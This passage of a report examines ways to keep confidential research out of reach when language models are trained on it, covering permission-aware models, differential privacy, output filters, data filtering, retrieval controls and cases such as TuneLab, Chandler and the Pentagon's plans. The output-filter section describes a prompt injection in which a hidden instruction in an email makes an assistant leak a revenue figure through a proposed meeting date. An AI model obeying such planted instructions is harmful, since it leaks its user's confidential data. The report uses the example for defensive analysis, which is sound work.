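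Newer designs, such as *Permit* (2026) and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adjust the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions. The second paper argues that cleanly separating protected knowledge from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without damaging the model. This is plausible if the model has already learned both together. FlexOlmo and Permissioned LLMs avoid the problem by training the parts separately from the start.

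In Permissioned LLMs and FlexOlmo, a user without permission gets the secret only if the surrounding system activates a part of the model that the user isn't allowed to use, or if someone steals that part. SudoLM relies on the model's learned behaviour, so every protected question carries some chance of failure. By the formula for repeated queries, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of questions.

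### Training with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change a model. It was the largest open-weight model of its kind when it was released. Google trained it on a collection of 13 trillion tokens already used for the Gemma 2 models.

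The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some passages. But VaultGemma was much less capable than a newer Gemma model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2 from 2019.

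| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Training also took a lot of compute. The published batch size and number of steps imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the collection.

VaultGemma's formal guarantee has an ε of 2, but it covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents. A report of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. In the worst case, the report would occupy 35 sequences and its guarantee would weaken to an ε of 70, which is too weak to rule anything out. For a long document, the absence of detected memorisation in tests is therefore better evidence of safety than the guarantee.

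*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured another drawback of differential privacy, false statements. Models wrote encyclopedia articles, and a program checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the program accepted 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although GPT-2's training had ended before the real articles existed.

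Models also learned little from fine-tuning with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on articles that included recent AI topics it could not have known. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of accepted claims on those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy (ε = 8), the share was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the topics.

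The researchers then trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without added noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At an ε of 13 or below, the model learned no facts even at that rate. The test used one small model and only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger models.

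A laboratory could rarely meet such thresholds, since even an important finding may appear in only a few dozen reports. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models tended to give incorrect information rather than omit what they had not learned, and an invented experimental result could waste weeks of a researcher's work.

Differential privacy can still work well when a model needs a general skill more than particular facts. In the hospital experiment by Szep and colleagues, it barely lowered the larger model's task score. A company could therefore use it to teach a model the format of its reports, but probably not their findings.

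### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answers and blocks any that appear to contain confidential information. Commercial filters usually look for patterns such as card numbers or medical records. Bhatt and colleagues point out that these filters can't detect whether an answer came from documents the user isn't allowed to read.

A filter would almost certainly miss the leak in the earlier example of Bob's email to Alice. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that day of the month. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Even Alice, who reads the draft before sending it, has no reason to object.

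Filters can also block harmless answers. The SudoLM paper argues that a model trained on both public and secret material may mix the two in any answer, so a filter may reject every answer to a question that could be answered from public knowledge alone. Neither group measured how often this happens.

To block a short research finding in any wording, a filter needs a description of it, so someone could steal the secret from the filter. The filter's refusals can also reveal the secret. A rival who suggests ten possible methods and gets a refusal for only one has probably learned which method the laboratory uses.

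### Public models without the secrets

A developer can also keep confidential research out of its public model and train a separate model on it for internal use. According to a large experiment with information about dangerous biology, this protects the research better than training the public model on it and trying to remove it later.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological weapons for some of the models. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective filter for the final stage sent such documents to a small language model for a second check. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated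 abilities.

Researchers compared filtering unwanted topics out of the training data with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals on those topics. Both worked about equally well against ordinary questions. But when the researchers retrained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of the dangerous topics, while the filtered models did not. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge typically failed within a few hundred steps.

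Leaving data out of training should protect confidential research even better than it keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of models. The attackers in this experiment could retrain the models on published papers about the missing topics. A rival has no copy of the laboratory's unpublished reports to train on, and a copy would already give it the information it wanted from the model.

Choosing what to leave out is also simpler for a laboratory. The biology filters had to search hundreds of millions of documents for suspicious content, while a laboratory can exclude its internal archive based on where the files are stored. It still has to check for less obvious ways the research could reach the public model. For example, if it trains the public model on answers written by the internal one, some of the know-how may transfer through distillation, even if no answer mentions a report.

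The public model lacks what it would have learned from the research, and the developer has to maintain two models. The SudoLM paper gives this extra work as a reason to build access control into one model instead. But the internal model can be the public one with an adapter, which takes far less compute to train than a second model from scratch.

### Retrieval as a substitute for training

The developer may not need to train an internal model if trusted operators can give the public model confidential documents through retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer unaided but did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The researchers consider this a weakness in an open-weight model, because anyone can supply the missing text. They see a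 possible advantage for a hosted model, since the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

Bhatt and colleagues extend their permission rule to retrieval. Before the search program adds a document to the prompt, it must check that everyone who will see the answer may read that document. If Alice replies to Bob and copies in Charlie, all three need permission. If any of them lacks it, the program leaves the document out or asks Alice for explicit consent.

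In the example with four documents, C could draw on all of them when working alone, on D1 to D3 in a conversation with A, and only on D1 once B joined. Larger groups get fewer documents, as they do with fine-tuning, but the system works out a new list for each conversation.

Retrieval probably works best when the answer is in one or two documents. If a researcher asks why an experiment failed, the search program can find the report. Know-how spread across hundreds of reports is harder to retrieve, because no single document states it and the prompt may not have room for all the reports. For example, a model that could read only a handful of applicants' files at a time might never have worked out the hidden rule for portal numbers.

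## Observed practice: who trains on confidential research and who may use the result

Several organisations have trained models on confidential material or plan to, although retrieval would avoid much of the trouble. The table lists eight arrangements that their owners or journalists have described in some detail. Some of the material is not research, but its owners faced the same choice about who may use the resulting model.

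| Model or project | Confidential training data | Who may use it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT (2023) | Bloomberg's archive of financial documents | Bloomberg | Bloomberg's own systems |
| ChipNeMo (2023) | Nvidia's chip designs, bug reports and documentation | Nvidia's engineers | Nvidia's own systems |
| Goose (2024) | Google's engineering know-how | Google's staff | Google's own systems |
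| TuneLab (2025) | Eli Lilly's laboratory results | Selected biotech companies | An outside host and the partners' machines |
| AI Structural Biology consortium (2025) | Protein structures from several drug companies | Member companies | Members' systems, linked by an outside firm |
| Foresight (2025, paused) | Health records of 57 million people in England | Approved researchers | NHS England's secure environment |
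| Chandler (2025) | Internal data of three US nuclear weapons laboratories | The laboratories | The laboratories' supercomputers |
| Pentagon plan (2026) | Classified military data | Defense Department staff | Accredited data centres |

None of the eight is an open-weight release or a public hosted service. They aren't a fair sample, though, because a company that mixed internal reports into a public chatbot's training data would have little reason to announce it.

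### Models kept inside one company

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, kept its model BloombergGPT to itself to protect the training data. Just over half of the training text came from an archive that the company had built up over decades. In their 2023 paper on the model, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues explained that attackers can extract text from a model's weights, so releasing the weights might amount to releasing the archive. They added that sharing the model only with selected researchers would not guarantee that it stayed with them. Meta's LLaMA had leaked from such a group a few weeks earlier. Much of the archive was web text, and Bloomberg's own journalism made up less than 1% of the training data, so the company was mostly protecting a valuable collection rather than individual secrets.

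The chip company Nvidia published its training method but did not release the model. *ChipNeMo* (2023) describes how Nvidia continued training Llama 2 on about 23 billion tokens, most of them from internal design code, documentation and bug reports. Engineers could use the model to answer questions, write scripts for design software and summarize long bug reports.

Google's Goose, a descendant of its Gemini models, helped staff write code. Business Insider reported in February 2024 that Google had trained it on 25 years of its engineering expertise so it could answer questions about technology that exists only at Google. Such a model has limited value to outsiders, who don't use that technology, but a rival could learn a good deal from it about how Google builds things.

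Whether these internal models follow RAND's same-boundary rule depends on who could already read the training files. Google has long let most of its engineers read most of its code, so a coding model for those engineers would expose little that they aren't already allowed to see. A chip company that restricts information about each unreleased product to one team would find it harder to follow the rule if all its designers used a single model.

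### Drug companies that share models

In September 2025, the American drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a platform that lets outsiders, including possible competitors, use models trained on Lilly's confidential research. According to *Lilly launches TuneLab platform*, the training data come from experiments on hundreds of thousands of molecules and cover how drugs behave in the body, safety and other preclinical results. Lilly describes TuneLab as an "equalizer" that gives smaller companies some of the tools its own scientists use.

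Selected partners pay no fee to use Lilly's TuneLab models but contribute training data. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly’s new AI platform could boost biotechs’ productivity* values the research behind the models at more than $1 billion and notes that Lilly could also benefit if its technology becomes an industry standard. Drug Discovery and Development reported that about a dozen startups had joined early on. Benchling (2026), which makes laboratory software, announced in January that it would extend TuneLab to its more than 1,300 biotech customers.

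TuneLab uses federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages the results and sends out an improved model. With three participants and a plain average, the new weights are

θ = (θ_A + θ_B + θ_C) / 3

The raw documents never leave their owners, but the weights carry some of the documents' content. If three participants average their weights into θ, participant A can subtract its own share to get θ_B + θ_C = 3θ − θ_A. With two participants, the same subtraction gives A the other's exact weights, and A can then apply the methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. With hundreds of participants, one company's share is too small to isolate this way. Whoever runs the server may still see each contribution separately, unless the participants encrypt their contributions or add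 noise to them first.

Lilly runs a different risk with its own secrets, because partners can query models already trained on its results. In the drug-discovery experiment by Krüger and colleagues, an attacker needed only one query to test whether a company had trained on a particular molecule. A partner could test 20 suspected molecules this way without standing out. If 1,300 companies each did so, that would make 26,000 tests, although few of those companies probably work on the same targets as Lilly. The experiment didn't include TuneLab's models, which may have better defences.

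Leakage risk also depends on where the models run. Lilly's announcement describes an outside host, while Drug Discovery and Development reports that partners run the models on their own infrastructure. Both can be true if the host coordinates the training and the models run locally. In that case, Lilly would depend on the software around the models to limit queries and stop partners from copying the weights.

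Lilly can probably be this open because many of its models perform narrow tasks. A model that outputs only a number for a molecule's solubility can't describe a failed project or name the researcher who ran it, whereas a language model trained on the underlying reports could.

The AI Structural Biology consortium lets only companies that contribute data use its model. Its members use software from Apheris to train OpenFold3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that each company has kept private. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson took part early, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex had joined. *Nature* reported that academics would not get the finished tool. The members want better predictions of how drugs bind to proteins, and public databases contain too few examples. Each member therefore gives its competitors some of the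 benefit of its data in return for some of the benefit of theirs.

### Health records inside the NHS

Strict limits on who may use a model don't settle whether an organisation should train it at all, as Foresight shows. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight to predict future illnesses, using records of about 57 million people with names and other direct identifiers removed. The model stayed inside NHS England's secure environment, where only approved researchers could use it, and only for COVID-19 studies.

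NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. They said nobody had told them that records collected from family doctors for pandemic research would be used to train an AI model. Their objection concerned who had agreed to the training, so restricting access to the model could not resolve it. A company that trains on data from its customers or research partners could face the same objection, even if only people inside one compartment can use the model.

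### Nuclear weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three American laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons, have built a shared language model called Chandler. Like TuneLab, it uses the federated-learning software NVIDIA FLARE. According to *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025), the laboratories exchange weights under a written agreement but keep their datasets separate.

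Max Carlson of Sandia gave the reasons in an August 2026 presentation. The laboratories' documents are not on the internet, so ordinary models answer questions about their work poorly. The documents are also hard to share, which limits retrieval. The laboratories want to share the model without sharing the data (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*).

That aim conflicts with the same-boundary rule. If staff at Los Alamos may not read Sandia's reports but may use a model trained on them, the model is meant to carry knowledge across the boundary. The laboratories may have good reasons to accept this, since all three work for the same part of the Energy Department and their staff are security-checked. They would then be relying on staff and building security to protect the secrets. Federated learning would mainly save them from putting all the files in one place.

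The project used versions of Llama 3 with one, eight and 70 billion weights. For some tests, the researchers divided about two billion tokens of public scientific papers among the laboratories, to compare the shared model with one trained on all the papers together. They also used the laboratories' own data, including about 150 million tokens from Sandia. That is a small collection for a language model, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that small collections leak more. The Llama weights are public, so anyone who obtained Chandler's weights could compare them with the originals. The researchers are still working out how to stop the model from memorising the shared data.

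Neither account shows that the prototype was trained on classified material. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the federal programme that funds the project, told Sandia Lab News that the weapons agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

The laboratories also use models that they haven't trained on their files. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a tool called Terrier that searches historic weapons documents on its classified network and answers questions about them in a chat window. OpenAI's o3 has run on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories share. Retrieval seems to be enough for finding an old report, while training is an attempt to give a model specialists' background knowledge.

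### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, companies' language models had only read such data while answering prompts. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into a data centre accredited for classified work, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the department would test the approach on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

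These conditions guard against thieves and the AI company itself. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more concerned about the department's own staff. He argued that the information would be unlikely to reach the public because only the military would use these versions, but that a model shared across the whole department could give people information they were not cleared to see.

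Mehta applies the point of the Bob and pay policies example to the military. Even a top-secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every top-secret document, because intelligence agencies also require a need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that "Compartmentalization goes out the window" with an assistant trained on everything. In his example, an Iraq analyst asks the assistant for the real names of American agents in Asia.

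Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for retrieval, and so has a commercial reason to prefer retrieval. The argument still holds, and the agencies' own practice supports it. In the systems German describes, the Iraq analyst's assistant can search only a library of documents about Iraq, and many systems delete the questions and answers after each session. In April 2026, about 14,000 teams in 27 agencies subscribed to one such service, Ask Sage.

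Official announcements since March have concerned the use of models on classified networks. On 1 May, the department, now also called the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers running their technology on networks for secret and more sensitive work, but does not mention training on the data there. By then, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform for unclassified work. If 1% of them gained access to a model trained on secrets, it would have more than 13,000 users, far more than a compartment could usefully include.

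The contracts might specify whether the companies may train on classified data, but the department has not published them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who asked for the full terms in July, complained that the department had told Congress little except that it may use the technology for any lawful operational purpose (Warren, 2026). She also asked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of suppliers, but not about what data the models would learn from.

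Events in September suggest a practical argument against training. The department had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use, and the department's research chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With retrieval, the department can connect a new model to the same documents. If it had trained Claude on them, it would have to repeat the training on each replacement and destroy or guard the old weights for as long as the secrets mattered.

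### What AI companies disclose

Little is public about whether AI companies train models on their own research, and their published descriptions of training data are too broad to tell. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's training and testing, lists data the company generated internally among the training data. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists information that its users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Both phrases probably refer to exercises written for training, but either could also cover a whole archive of experiment reports.

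Goose is a partial exception, but the details came from the press and concern engineering know-how in general. A company that announced it had trained a model on its research would reveal something about its methods, since a rival could then start asking that model the right questions. One would therefore expect a company to stay silent whether or not it had trained such a model.

Use inside the companies is just as hard to observe. Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research in April 2025, warned that companies could run their most advanced systems internally with little scrutiny, though they acknowledged there was no public evidence either way. They also examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and concluded that, in most cases, the word "deploy" could cover a system that only its developer uses. Regulators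 may therefore already have some power to ask about internal models, including what they were trained on.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Companies did restrict several well-known models in 2026, but for fear of misuse. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Trump administration had asked for the restriction because of cybersecurity risks, and it approved the partners. OpenAI did not name them, but there were roughly 20, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The company said such government control should not become the norm and that it hoped to offer the model more widely within weeks.

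The episode shows that a developer can quickly limit a commercial model to a couple of dozen customers. It is much weaker evidence that such a limit would protect secrets. The government was concerned about hacking, not about whether a partner competed with OpenAI. A partner may also be a firm with thousands of employees. And if the restriction lasted only a few weeks, anyone could then query the model for a secret in its weights.

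Anthropic vets users of Claude Mythos 5.2, but this can't protect research in the weights because the public can use the same model, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.2. Anthropic presumably believes either that prompts couldn't extract valuable research from the weights or that the risk is acceptable. Reported unauthorised access to an earlier Mythos model also suggests that vetting doesn't always keep out people without approval.

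Restricted access is also easy to withdraw, even from a powerful user. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits. A developer that had handed over the weights would have had to trust the agency to delete them.

### Fewer outside testers

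Restricting access to a model makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered that ChatGPT output training text when asked to repeat a word forever, and an ordinary user recovered Anthropic's document about Claude's character. Neither would have had the chance if access had been limited to 20 approved companies. If a restricted model leaks training text, its owner may learn of it only if a partner notices and reports it.

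Outsiders also find it harder to judge whether a restriction is justified. After Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News reports that many cybersecurity experts criticised the government's action. Stamos could make the comparison because some of the evidence had reached people outside Anthropic and the government, but outsiders may have nothing to review if a model never leaves its developer.

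A developer can admit outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did with METR. This is a better substitute for public scrutiny when the fault is leakage than for most other faults, because members of the public probably wouldn't recognise an unpublished memo in a model's answer. An evaluator who has the memo can look for it and, with access to the model's probabilities, can measure even a one-in-a-million chance that it will appear without sending a million queries.

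But this works only if the developer gives the evaluator the right documents and lets it publish unwelcome results. METR's redacted assessment shows how much of a finding the public may not see. A developer can also choose an evaluator it expects to be friendly, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

Government testers are more independent of the companies, but not necessarily more open. The National Security Agency has a leading role in the voluntary programme for testing new models, and its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all of them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the official did not say which companies were taking part. The programme examines risks to national security, so it has little reason to check whether a model would reveal to one AI company how another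 trains its systems.

### Advantage in a few hands

A restricted model gives its users an advantage over those without access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies advanced models before the public, as possibly one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. Academics face a similar disadvantage with the drug companies' protein model.

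Stix and colleagues are most concerned about the developers themselves. An AI company can use its best model to speed up its own research and build a better one, then repeat the process with the new model. The top companies would widen their lead, and they might stop offering their strongest models to customers because keeping them is worth more. Eventually, in their view, a company could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders understood what was happening.

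A developer can release a model publicly and still keep its research secret by confining the research to an adapter for its own staff. Lilly's TuneLab extends the benefit beyond staff to small companies that could never have afforded to produce the data, but Lilly chooses the partners and sets the terms.

How well this answer works depends on how much the confidential training adds. If it mostly teaches a model the names of internal tools, the public version will be nearly as useful, and outsiders lose little from the restriction. If training on ten years of failed experiments makes the internal version far better at AI research, the restriction also denies outsiders that advantage. No published comparison shows which case is closer to the truth, and the companies that could make one have little reason to publish it.

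### Oversight of internal use

When only a company's own staff can use a model, nobody outside the company sees what it does, who uses it or what it was trained on. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an internal team and a separate board to oversee internal use. They also want companies to write a description of each advanced system before using it internally, and to share the description with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

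The need to keep research secret does not justify secrecy about every aspect of how models are trained on it and who may use them. A company could state that it trains an internal model on experiment reports, that 3,000 employees may use it, and that it checks their permissions against the training files. A rival would gain something by learning that the model exists, but would learn none of its contents. The Pentagon could likewise tell Congress whether it trains models on classified data without revealing any of the data.

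Reviewers can't answer some questions without seeing the secrets, such as whether an internal model reveals one team's work to another. Each reviewer admitted is another person who might leak. By the formula for leaks by people, with a 0.1% chance per person per year, ten reviewers have about a 1% chance of at least one leak in a year. On the same assumption, a company whose 5,000 employees can already use the model has a 99.3% chance, so it can hardly refuse ten reviewers because of how many people they add. For a compartment of 50 people, ten reviewers would raise the chance from 4.9% to 5.8%. That is a meaningful increase, and a company might reasonably ask for fewer reviewers or make them work on its premises.
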